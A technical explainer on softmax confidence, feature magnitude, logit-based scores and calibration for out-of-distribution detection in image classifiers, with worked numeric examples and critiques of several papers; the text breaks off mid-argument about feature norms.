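# Softmax Confidence and Feature Magnitude as Signals for Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection

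## The two signals and the two tasks

Softmax confidence and feature magnitude are rough measures of how far to trust a neural-network classifier's output, and both take almost no extra computation to obtain. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Its softmax confidence is the probability it gives to the class it picks. Its feature magnitude is the length, or norm, of the feature vector, an internal list of numbers from which the network computes that probability.

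Engineers want these signals for two tasks. Calibration means that the stated probability matches how often the classifier is right, so that when a doctor sees "95%" beside a diagnosis, about 95% of such diagnoses are correct. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs from a different source than the training data, mostly inputs of a kind the classifier never learned, such as a picture of an aeroplane given to a network that has classes only for cats and dogs. The two signals are related because the network computes the probability from the feature vector whose length is the other signal, but this doesn't mean that they carry the same information or that either can do both tasks.

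### From image to probability

Take a classifier with three classes (cat, dog and truck) and send it a photograph of a cat. A stack of layers turns the pixels into the feature vector h, the activations of the last hidden layer. In practice h usually has hundreds of entries or more. Two will do here, so let h = (3, 4). The final layer stores one weight vector w_k for each class k, and the unnormalised score of that class, its logit, is the dot product l_k = w_k · h. (Most networks also add a constant to each logit, the bias, which is zero in this example.) With w_cat = (0, 1), w_dog = (1, −0.25) and w_truck = (−1, 0.5), the logits come out at 4, 2 and −1. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

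p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

This gives 0.876 for cat, 0.118 for dog and 0.006 for truck. Researchers have built detection scores from every stage of the computation:

| Score | Computed from | Value for this image |
|---|---|---|
| Feature magnitude, L2 (square root of the sum of squares) | feature vector | 5 |
| Feature magnitude, L1 (sum of absolute values) | feature vector | 7 |
| Maximum logit | logits | 4 |
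| Energy score, log Σ_k exp(l_k) | logits | 4.13 |
| Softmax confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP) | probabilities | 0.876 |

All five are post-hoc scores, computed from a trained network without changing it. By convention, a higher score indicates a more familiar input.

Feature magnitude is computed before the class weights are applied, so it isn't tied to any class. It also has no natural unit, so a length of 5 may be long for one network and short for another. Softmax confidence always lies between 1/K and 1 for a classifier with K classes, and it already looks like a probability. But softmax cannot return "none of the known classes", as Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) pointed out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. Given the aeroplane, the network above still divides the full 100% among cat, dog and truck.

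### Calibration and its error

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) illustrates calibration with a weather forecast: collect all the days with a forecast of 60% rain, and it should have rained on 60% of them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the version for classifiers. Of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Write Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence, and perfect calibration is the condition

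P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test set can check this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share a value. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the n test predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number n_m of predictions in it:

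ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions with confidence 0.95, of which eight are right, and ten with confidence 0.60, of which six are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.075. Temperature scaling, the common repair, divides all logits by one positive number T before the softmax.

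Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and it holds only for a particular mix of data. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that a classifier can stay calibrated at two different class balances only if its every output is 0 or 1, and correct. For example, if a classifier gives some class a probability of 0.6 on each of ten inputs, and six of them belong to the class, the probability matches the true frequency. Duplicating those six, to simulate the class becoming more common, raises the true frequency to 12 in 16, or 75%, but the classifier still outputs 0.6.

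Unfamiliar inputs cause a worse version of this problem. When an input belongs to a class the network never learned, any class it predicts is wrong. If we add 100 such inputs, also at confidence 0.8, to Guo and colleagues' 100 predictions, only 80 of the 200 are right, so the calibrated confidence drops from 0.8 to 0.4. This value depends on how many unfamiliar inputs are added, so researchers mostly state calibration for in-distribution (ID) data, which are inputs from the distribution on which the classifier trained.

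### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector computes a score for each input and accepts the input if the score clears a threshold. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) could cover any change in the data, including familiar classes under new conditions (noisy photographs, cartoon cats), but most work on detection concerns new classes. These can be close to the training classes (near-OOD) or far from them (far-OOD). *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for apes and bears, for which a picture of a meerkat is near-OOD and a picture of a house number is far-OOD.

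The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, an interpretation the benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) also gives. Guessing therefore gives 50%. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.5. The ID input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

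FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, lowered until the detector accepts 95% of the ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts. With only three ID inputs, the detector must accept all three to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.6. The detector then accepts the OOD input at 0.7 and rejects the one at 0.5, which gives an FPR95 of 50%. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still accept half of the OOD inputs. The follow-up benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports both measures because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, while FPR95 reflects performance at a specific one.

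### A number against an ordering

Both detection measures, AUROC and FPR95, depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores in the example by ten, or squaring them, would leave both measures unchanged but would change the ECE a great deal. Calibration requires a number that matches a frequency on familiar data, whereas detection requires only an ordering between familiar and unfamiliar data.

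So a score can be perfect at one task and useless at the other. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on ID data and outputs a confidence of 0.9 for every input has an ECE of zero. But its FPR95 is 100% and its AUROC is 50%, since every ID input ties with every OOD input and a tie counts as half. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) uses a similar constant to show that calibration doesn't even guarantee useful classification: on balanced two-class data, a predictor that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but no better than random guessing. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that calibration and ranking are independent requirements. They also point out that choosing a cut-off doesn't require calibrated scores, which I think people often miss.

 

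One can set the threshold on held-out data, for instance to filter out 20% of cases, without interpreting the score as a probability.

An out-of-distribution detector can use feature magnitude directly, whether or not it has a unit. Calibration first requires fitting a function that turns magnitudes into probabilities, so the resulting ECE depends on both that function and the magnitude.

### Three questions about one prediction

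Discussions of a network's "uncertainty" often conflate three questions: whether a probability is right (calibration), whether a prediction is wrong (misclassification detection), and whether an input is unfamiliar (OOD detection). Misclassification detection ranks ID predictions so that wrong ones score lower than right ones.

Correcting the probabilities does not necessarily make errors easier to spot, as the twenty predictions from the ECE example show. Fourteen were right and six were wrong, which gives 84 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 32 pairs, and the two are tied in 40. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC for misclassification detection is 52/84, or 62%. Lowering every 0.95 to 0.80 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 62%.

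A single score could in principle detect both misclassifications and OOD inputs perfectly, if it ranked correct ID predictions highest, incorrect ID predictions next and OOD inputs lowest. But the usual OOD benchmark counts a misclassified ID image only as in-distribution, and Jaeger and colleagues object that this rewards a score for leaving the error unflagged. They argue that if the purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes, the evaluation should measure how well a score detects them.

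Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show that uncertainty about an image's label can be a poor guide to whether the image is unfamiliar. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, contain objects from several classes. Networks trained on ImageNet gave much less certain outputs for these photographs, which are in-distribution by definition, and scores computed from the logits separated them from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as certain about pictures of striped textures, a category outside the training classes, as about ordinary in-distribution images, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 models, the average FPR95 of softmax confidence, maximum logit, energy score and entropy was over 60%.

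Scores computed from the feature vector can fail too. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A score based on distance from the training features reached an AUROC of 0.537 because the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. They didn't test feature length here, but where two sets of feature vectors coincide, their lengths do too. They conclude from cases like this that the whole approach is misspecified and has no easy fix. The cases show that training doesn't require a classifier to learn what separates its classes from everything else, but they don't show that the scores fail on average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that softmax confidence remains highly competitive on benchmarks.

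Many papers phrase the distinction in terms of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or overlap in the data themselves, as with a scrawled digit halfway between 1 and 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could supply, as when a network trained on digits receives a picture of a shirt. (Both examples are from Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*; *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the division is itself incoherent.)

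Pearce and colleagues treat OOD detection as dependent on good estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues disagree, arguing that epistemic uncertainty differs from unfamiliarity: with unlimited ID data, the uncertainty about the network's parameters would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Their argument is convincing for the model they tried it on, a single linear layer, where detection got worse as the training data grew. It is weaker for a large network, because many settings of the parameters can agree on every familiar input and still differ on unfamiliar ones.

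### Where the two signals come from

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed softmax confidence as a baseline for detecting both errors and OOD inputs. Softmax confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). For OOD inputs, it separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%.

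In the same paper they warned that the probability "viewed in isolation can be misleading". The wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 80%. When they fed random noise to the digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%, even though the noise contained no digit. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because most real digits scored even higher. Confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar data less well when the two were similar. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% against tweets and 61% against blogs.

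Hendrycks and Gimpel also beat their baseline by adding a module that used the network's internal representations. On distorted or foreign speech, it raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%. But they trained the module on artificially noised examples, so the gain doesn't show that an unmodified classifier's features hold that much extra information.

The case for feature magnitude goes back to Dhamija and colleagues in 2018. They trained a small network on MNIST digits, with a two-entry feature vector so that they could plot it, and then gave it inputs from outside the ten classes. The average L2 feature magnitude was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for the unknown inputs. The standard deviations were large (27.5 and 18.5), and Dhamija and colleagues claimed only that the magnitudes of unknown inputs are "often lower". Pearce and colleagues saw the same tendency in 2021 in larger networks trained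 on several image collections.

Softmax confidence did poorly on the same small network. With a threshold strict enough to let through only 1% of characters from Devanagari, an Indian script, the network accepted and correctly classified under 8% of the digits. When the threshold let through 10% of the characters, that figure rose to 90%. Dhamija and colleagues then designed a training loss that widens the gap in feature length. They report no detection rate for feature length alone on an ordinary network, so the threefold difference in average length was a reason to try length as a detector but did not show that it beats softmax confidence.

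## How feature magnitude enters the softmax probability

Each logit is a dot product, which splits into two lengths and an angle. If θ_k is the angle between the feature vector h and the weight vector w_k, then

l_k = ‖h‖ · ‖w_k‖ · cos θ_k

where ‖·‖ is the L2 length. (The L1 length doesn't give such a product, so feature magnitude means the L2 version throughout this section.) In the earlier cat example, h = (3, 4) has length 5, the cat vector has length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, which gives the logit of 4. The same factor of 5 sits in the logits for dog and truck.

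### Length as an inverse temperature

Scaling the feature vector by a positive factor c multiplies all logits by c, which has the same effect as dividing them by a temperature of 1/c. Pearce and colleagues therefore interpret feature magnitude as an inverse temperature. If the cat's feature vector shrinks by half, to (1.5, 2), the logits drop from 4, 2 and −1 to 2, 1 and −0.5, and the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.69, as it would at T = 2. However, feature magnitude varies from input to input, while temperature scaling applies the same T to all of them.

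They also prove that, for a fixed direction, a shorter feature vector means lower confidence. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(l_c), where c is the predicted class, gives

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠c} exp(−(l_c − l_k)))

Each gap l_c − l_k is zero or positive and grows in proportion to ‖h‖. A longer feature vector therefore shrinks the exponentials and raises p_c. At length zero, each of the K classes has probability 1/K. As the length grows, p_c approaches 1, unless several classes tie for the largest logit, in which case they share the probability equally.

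*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) scores each input by how sharply the loss curves around its feature vector h. This curvature vanishes when a long feature vector pushes the softmax towards 0 and 1, so the method divides h by ‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1. This in effect gives each input its own temperature. Setting α = 1 gives every feature vector length 1, and α = 0.5 reduces a length of 9 to 3. The method uses α near 1 on CIFAR and about 0.2 on ImageNet, where it keeps more of the length as a cue.

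All of this applies to a trained network. During training, temperature also affects what the network learns, and *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports that temperature directly changes the norm of the logits.

### Three classes at 120 degrees

Suppose a network has three classes, no biases, and weight vectors of length 1 that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. This is the most even arrangement possible. Pearce and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, even spacing minimises the usual training loss with a penalty on large weights, and they found roughly even spacing in trained networks. Four feature vectors are enough to separate length from confidence:

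| Feature vector | Length | Logits | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with class 1 | 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.69 |
| Aligned with class 1 | 3 | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 0.98 |
| On the boundary between classes 1 and 2 | 3 | 1.5, 1.5, −3 | 0.50 |
| Aligned with class 1 at length 1, plus a component of length 5 orthogonal to all weights | 5.1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.69 |

Tripling the length of the aligned vector raises its confidence from 0.69 to 0.98. On the boundary, the two leading classes have equal logits at any length, so the confidence cannot exceed 0.50. The aligned vector of length 1 therefore has higher confidence than the boundary vector of length 3, and detectors based on length and on softmax confidence would rank these two inputs in opposite orders.

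The last vector points mostly out of the plane of the weights. Its length is √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1, but the component perpendicular to the plane has a dot product of zero with every weight vector, so it doesn't change any logit. The ResNet-18 networks that Pearce and colleagues trained have feature vectors with 512 entries. Ten weight vectors span at most ten dimensions, so in a ten-class network at least 502 dimensions of the feature space have no effect on the logits.

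Softmax confidence and feature magnitude both depend on the feature vector, but neither determines the other. Two inputs can have the same confidence at different magnitudes (0.69 at magnitudes 1 and 5.1) or different confidences at the same magnitude (0.98 and 0.50 at magnitude 3).

How much length a given confidence requires depends on the direction. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, derive a length that guarantees a probability above 1 − ε for class c:

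‖h‖ > [log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(K − 1)] / [‖w_c‖ cos θ_c − max_{k≠c} ‖w_k‖ cos θ_k]

In the three-class example, the numerator for 95% confidence is 3.64. For an aligned vector, the denominator is 1.5, so the required length is 2.43. Ten degrees from the boundary, the denominator is only 0.30, and the length that guarantees 95% confidence rises to about 12. On the boundary, the denominator is zero, so no length gives 95% confidence.

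The angle to the nearest weight vector does not determine the confidence either. Pearce and colleagues prove that, for two or three classes with evenly spaced weight vectors, turning a feature vector of fixed length away from the nearest weight vector always lowers the confidence. They give an approximate argument for many classes. With unevenly spaced weight vectors, turning away can raise the confidence. In their example, the weight vectors are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The feature vector (1, 0) lies exactly along the third and gets a confidence of 0.67. The feature vector (0.9, −0.44) has almost the same length and a cosine of only 0.90 with the third weight vector (the paper prints 0.8), yet it gets 0.70. Its confidence is higher because it is also turned away from the first weight vector, which lowers the logit of class 1 more than that of class 3.

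They condense their account into one formula, in which confidence depends only on the length and the largest cosine:

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖h‖ (1/(K − 1) + max cos θ)))

The formula exactly matches both aligned vectors in the table, but it gives 0.91 for the boundary vector, where the true value is 0.50. It assumes that all classes other than the predicted one are equally far away, but on a boundary the second most likely class is as close as the predicted one. Pearce and colleagues present the formula as trading accuracy for readability, and it is least accurate for ambiguous inputs, where confidence should be low.

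Biases add another complication because they don't grow with the feature vector. If class 2 in the three-class network has a bias of 2, a feature vector of length zero gives a prediction of class 2 with a confidence of 0.79. At length 1 in the direction of class 1, the confidence falls to 0.57 because the features partly offset the bias. At length 3, the prediction switches to class 1, with a confidence of 0.91. Pearce and colleagues treat the bias as the weight on an extra feature fixed at 1, but an input can increase the magnitude of the other features without changing that one. The biases they measured in trained networks were small, so this probably matters little in practice.

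### What the softmax discards

The logits (3, 1, 1) and (10, 8, 8) both give a confidence of 0.79. Adding 7 to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(7), and this factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax. Scaling the logits does not cancel in this way, so doubling the first set to (6, 2, 2) raises the confidence to 0.96. The softmax therefore discards a constant added to all logits but keeps their scale. The full list of probabilities determines every difference between logits, since log(p_i / p_j) = l_i − l_j.

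A shared constant can come from the biases or from the features. Let w̄ be the average of the weight vectors. Every logit contains the term w̄ · h, which is the same for all classes, so it cancels in the softmax. If the weights average to zero, as they do at 120 degrees, this term is always zero, so the logits in the table sum to zero for each input. Without biases, one could recover them exactly from the three probabilities.

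The maximum logit and the energy score do retain the shared constant. Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability shows how the three scores fit together:

log MSP = l_max − log Σ_k exp(l_k) = maximum logit − energy score

At T = 1 the energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes for the version with the opposite sign. The energy score therefore exceeds the maximum logit by −log MSP, which lies between zero and log K. For the cat, the difference is 4.13 − 4 = 0.13, which is −log 0.876. With ten classes the difference is at most 2.3, and for a confident prediction it is close to zero.

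Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced the identity in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* to argue against softmax confidence. Familiar inputs tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

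This pair is weaker evidence than it looks. Both scores rank the house number lower, and AUROC depends only on the order. The identity implies that the maximum logits were about 11.19 and 7.10, so the energy score added almost nothing to the maximum logit here. The subtraction is also not necessarily harmful, because it removes irrelevant variation that the two terms share. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the energy score had the better average FPR95, but softmax confidence had the higher AUROC on two of the six OOD collections.

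Limited numerical precision can erase differences in confidence between inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 when the largest logit leads the others by about 17, so all such inputs tie. In the three-class example, an aligned feature vector reaches this point at a length of about 12. Pearce and colleagues call this saturation, and where it caused trouble they multiplied the feature vector by 0.1 before the softmax.

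### Does softmax confidence ignore magnitude?

Papers on OOD detection often say that the softmax discards magnitude. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) write that it discards "absolute magnitudes". Similarly, van den Bergh and colleagues class softmax confidence as not magnitude-aware because the softmax considers only the relative differences between logits. This is right about the overall level of the logits but wrong about feature magnitude, because without biases those differences are proportional to the length of the feature vector. In the same paper, van den Bergh and colleagues derive a bound under which a long enough feature vector guarantees a high probability, and the bound depends on this proportionality.

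Their classification does reflect a real difference in behaviour. Doubling the length of the boundary vector in the table doubles its maximum logit from 1.5 to 3 but leaves its softmax confidence at 0.50. Like feature magnitude, the maximum logit is also higher for the boundary vector than for the aligned vector of length 1, while softmax confidence is lower. The logits sum to zero, so this difference does not come from softmax discarding a constant shared by all of them. Softmax confidence depends on the gaps between the largest logit and the others, and on a boundary a longer feature vector raises the closest competing logit by the same amount.

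Liang and colleagues support their claim with two sets of logits that both give a confidence of 0.70: (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50). They describe the second as a much more confident prediction. But subtracting 0.42 from each of its logits gives (0.56, −1.05, −0.92), which is nearly the first set, so the two differ mainly by a shared constant and hardly at all in scale. The second set even has the smaller L2 norm. Their proposed score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change this score either, and it is about 1.54 for both sets. Their example therefore supports the maximum logit, which differs between the sets (0.56 and 0.98), rather than LogitGap.

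Other papers describe the loss differently. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) says that the softmax may mask signals in "relative logit magnitudes". The softmax does discard the ratios between logits, since (3, 1, 1) and (10, 8, 8) give the same probabilities, but it preserves the differences. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) says that the softmax compresses the logits, especially when they are close together. With three classes, the compression is far stronger when they are far apart. If the two losing logits are equal, raising the winner's lead from 0 to 1 increases its probability from 0.33 to 0.58, while raising the lead from 10 to 11 increases it by less than 0.0001. With a thousand classes, close logits all get probabilities near 0.001. But compressing a single score doesn't change the order of the inputs, so compression alone cannot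 affect AUROC.

### Temperature can change the order

One might expect temperature to be irrelevant to detection for the same reason, since it only makes every prediction more or less confident. With two classes this is correct. The confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/T)), so the input with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more classes, temperature can reverse the order:

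| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 0 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

At a low temperature, the closest rival dominates the sum in the denominator. The first input leads its runner-up by 2 and the second leads by 3, so the second has the higher confidence. At a high temperature, all rivals count about equally, so confidence depends on the average lead. This is 7 for the first input and 3 for the second, so the first now has the higher confidence. Adjusting the temperature can improve a detector because it can change how inputs rank. *Igeood* (2022) describes one such detector, ODIN, which replaces the ordinary softmax confidence with a temperature-scaled one and adds a small perturbation to the input.

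The average lead is Liang and colleagues' LogitGap. As the temperature rises, the ranking by softmax confidence therefore converges to the ranking by LogitGap over all classes. Liang and colleagues claim the opposite, that the advantage of LogitGap grows with temperature because the softmax loses more information. On any finite set of inputs without ties, the two rankings become identical once the temperature is high enough, apart from rounding, and so do their AUROC and FPR95. (Liang and colleagues also propose a version that uses only the largest few logits, which this argument doesn't cover.)

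Halving the length of every feature vector in a network would not change their order by length, but it could change their order by softmax confidence, just as setting the temperature to T = 2 can.

### Lengths and angles of real inputs

This algebra does not determine the lengths or directions of real feature vectors. If the weights were evenly spaced and every feature vector lay along the weight vector of its predicted class, confidence would rise with length alone, so confidence and magnitude would rank all inputs identically. If all feature vectors had the same length, magnitude would be useless for detection, and softmax confidence would depend only on direction.

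Liang and colleagues measured the logits of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 images, the largest logit averaged 9.02 and the other nine averaged −0.12. On photographs of house numbers, these averages were 5.51 and 0.84, so the average gap fell from 9.14 to 4.67. Shorter feature vectors would reduce the gap, but so would a wider angle between the feature vectors and the weight vector of the predicted class, and the logits alone are not enough to distinguish these two causes.

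The softmax discards the mean logit over the ten classes, which was 0.79 for the familiar images and 1.31 for the unfamiliar house numbers. Removing it therefore widens the average separation between the two collections in this case. The effect on AUROC also depends on how much the values vary within each collection, which averages don't show.

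## Theories of why features are smaller on unfamiliar inputs

Liang and colleagues' house-number images could have small logit gaps because their feature vectors are shorter or because those vectors form wider angles with the weight vectors. Pearce and colleagues measured both quantities in ResNet-18 networks trained on five image collections. Unfamiliar images tended to have a lower L2 feature magnitude and a lower maximum cosine between the feature vector and any weight vector. Both tendencies must come from what the networks learn.

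### Filters for known features

Pearce and colleagues attribute the smaller features to the way a convolutional network filters information. Each filter slides over the image, or over the previous layer's output, and responds most strongly where the local pattern matches its weights. Training tunes the filters to patterns that distinguish the training classes, and other information tends to be lost before the last layer. A photograph of a house number contains few of the patterns that separate cats from trucks, so the filters respond weakly and the feature vector is short. The patterns the photograph does contain rarely occur in the combinations found in a training class, so the feature vector isn't well aligned with any class's weight vector. Pearce and colleagues call this filtering an implicit bias because it helps detection even though the network wasn't trained for it.

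One test of the filtering effect used a digit classifier that takes 9 × 9 images of black or white pixels. Of the 2^81 possible images, 2^27 (about 134 million) were drawn at random, and those with the highest softmax confidence were picked out. These were noisy, but they all contained digit-like features. In another test, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) were each used in turn as the unfamiliar data. Extra layers soon stopped improving accuracy but continued to improve the AUROC, which suggests that depth strengthens the filtering.

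### Missing what is familiar

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes nearly the same mechanism and applies it to detection. Under this hypothesis, detectors based on the maximum logit succeed mainly because familiar features are absent, not because new ones are present. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs may have no feature for wings, so the wings in a picture of an aeroplane add nothing to the feature vector. The maximum logit drops because the picture has no fur or paws.

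A network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had about ten active features (those with an activation above 1) on images of those six classes, and about six on images of the other four classes.

They then checked whether the missing activations belonged to the object or to its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as birds, boats and trains, and blurred the object in each photograph but not the background. They called a feature a presence feature if blurring reduced its activation and an absence feature if blurring raised it. Next they took 857 photographs of seven kinds of object that the classifier had never learned. For each photograph, they compared every feature's contribution to the largest logit (its activation times its weight) with its average contribution on familiar images.

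In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, presence features with positive weights lowered the logit by 6.23, while all other object-related features together lowered it by 1.29. Presence features with positive weights also accounted for nearly all the variation in the score across the 857 photographs. In the unfamiliar photographs with the highest maximum logits, these features contributed more than they did on an average familiar image, so a detector will miss those photographs. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this kind of error a "familiarity trap", in which the classifier confidently mistakes a new class for a similar one from its training data.

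Most of the remaining 1.29 came from absence features with negative weights. When such a feature becomes more active, it lowers the logit but lengthens the feature vector. Feature magnitude may therefore not reflect some of the evidence that the maximum logit does, although the amount was small in this photograph.

The hypothesis can be tested with a photograph of a familiar dog beside an unfamiliar machine. The dog still activates the dog features, so the maximum logit should stay high and the detector should accept the image. A detector that responded to novelty would reject it. Feature magnitude should also fail to flag the image, because the machine doesn't remove the dog's activations. If the network averages its features over the whole image, a small dog may produce weaker ones, but this would also happen beside a familiar object. The blurring experiment can't test this prediction because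 Dietterich and Guyer excluded photographs with several objects from its image collection.

### Evenly spread class weights

Short or oddly directed feature vectors help a softmax detector only if they produce low confidence. Whether they do depends on the class weights, which are the subject of Pearce and colleagues' other implicit bias. A detector that accepts 95% of the training data rejects an unfamiliar input only if the input's confidence is in the range of the lowest 5%, so the feature vector must lie close to a boundary between classes. Under Pearce and colleagues' assumptions, this low-confidence region is largest when the weight vectors are evenly spread, like the three at 120 degrees.

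They tested the idea by freezing the final weights of a small network in various arrangements and training the remaining layers on three MNIST digits, with Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data. Every arrangement reached about 99.5% accuracy, but the AUROC was high only for the evenly spread weights and for ordinary trainable weights.

This is better evidence than a correlation across networks, because they changed the weights deliberately. But the test was small, with three runs of two epochs (passes through the training data) for each arrangement. Freezing the weights also changes which features the earlier layers learn, so the position of the boundaries may not be the only cause of the lower AUROC. Real networks with many classes are also less neatly arranged, because the weight vectors of related classes, such as breeds of dog, point in somewhat similar directions.

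Feature magnitude doesn't depend directly on how the class weights are arranged. So even if unfamiliar inputs always had smaller features, a poor arrangement could make softmax confidence unreliable for detecting them while magnitude still worked.

### Extrapolation and overlap

Pearce and colleagues also described two ways softmax confidence fails. In extrapolation, an unfamiliar input's feature vector lies away from all the training features but still far from any class boundary, so confidence is high. In feature overlap, the vector lies among the training features, so no score computed from it can distinguish it from those of familiar inputs. In their example of overlap, a network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence.

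To estimate how much each cause matters, they trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five datasets, using the other four as OOD data. They compared softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, with an estimate of how dense the training features are around an input's feature vector. Entropy did slightly better than softmax confidence. The density score can reject feature vectors that extrapolate, so they attributed its advantage over entropy to extrapolation. They attributed its remaining shortfall from an AUROC of 100% to overlap.

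| Training data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Loss from extrapolation | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The losses are in percentage points, with small discrepancies from rounding. The paper prints 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but both the density score and the mean require 10.7.)

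On average, overlap accounts for more of the loss than extrapolation, contrary to the common view that softmax fails because it extrapolates. However, much of the difference comes from CIFAR-100, without which the average losses are 4.9 points for overlap and 4.7 for extrapolation. The method also counts any flaw in the density estimate as overlap, and its extrapolation figure includes losses from ambiguous training images that rightly get low confidence. The safest conclusion is that overlap accounts for more of the loss on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and extrapolation for more on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

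Feature magnitude can't help with overlap. It might help with extrapolation, but only if the stray vectors are short.

Overlap almost disappeared in a second set of networks, which Pearce and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on satellite images, tissue slides, pets, flowers or beans. The density score averaged 100.0% and entropy averaged 99.5%. Pearce and colleagues credit the pre-training, but they also changed the data. Satellite images and flowers look much less alike than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do, so the second task was probably easier.

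### Length as the confidence of a hidden classifier

In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that feature magnitude, measured as L1 length, is itself the confidence of a classifier they construct from the network's own weights.

Take a fully connected network without biases, built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For a given input, every unit is either on or off, so the layers above any chosen hidden layer reduce to a single matrix. Multiplying that layer's activations by the matrix gives the logits. At the last hidden layer, the activations are the feature vector h and the rows of the matrix are the class weight vectors w_k. (At earlier layers, the matrix changes with the input.)

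Binarising the matrix replaces each positive entry with +1 and every other entry with −1. The binarised row for class k, b_k, gives the logit b_k · h of a cruder "hidden classifier". This logit adds the activations that have a +1 and subtracts those that have a −1. ReLU activations are never negative, so the logit cannot exceed the L1 length of h, which adds all of them. The two are equal if every active unit has a +1 for that class.

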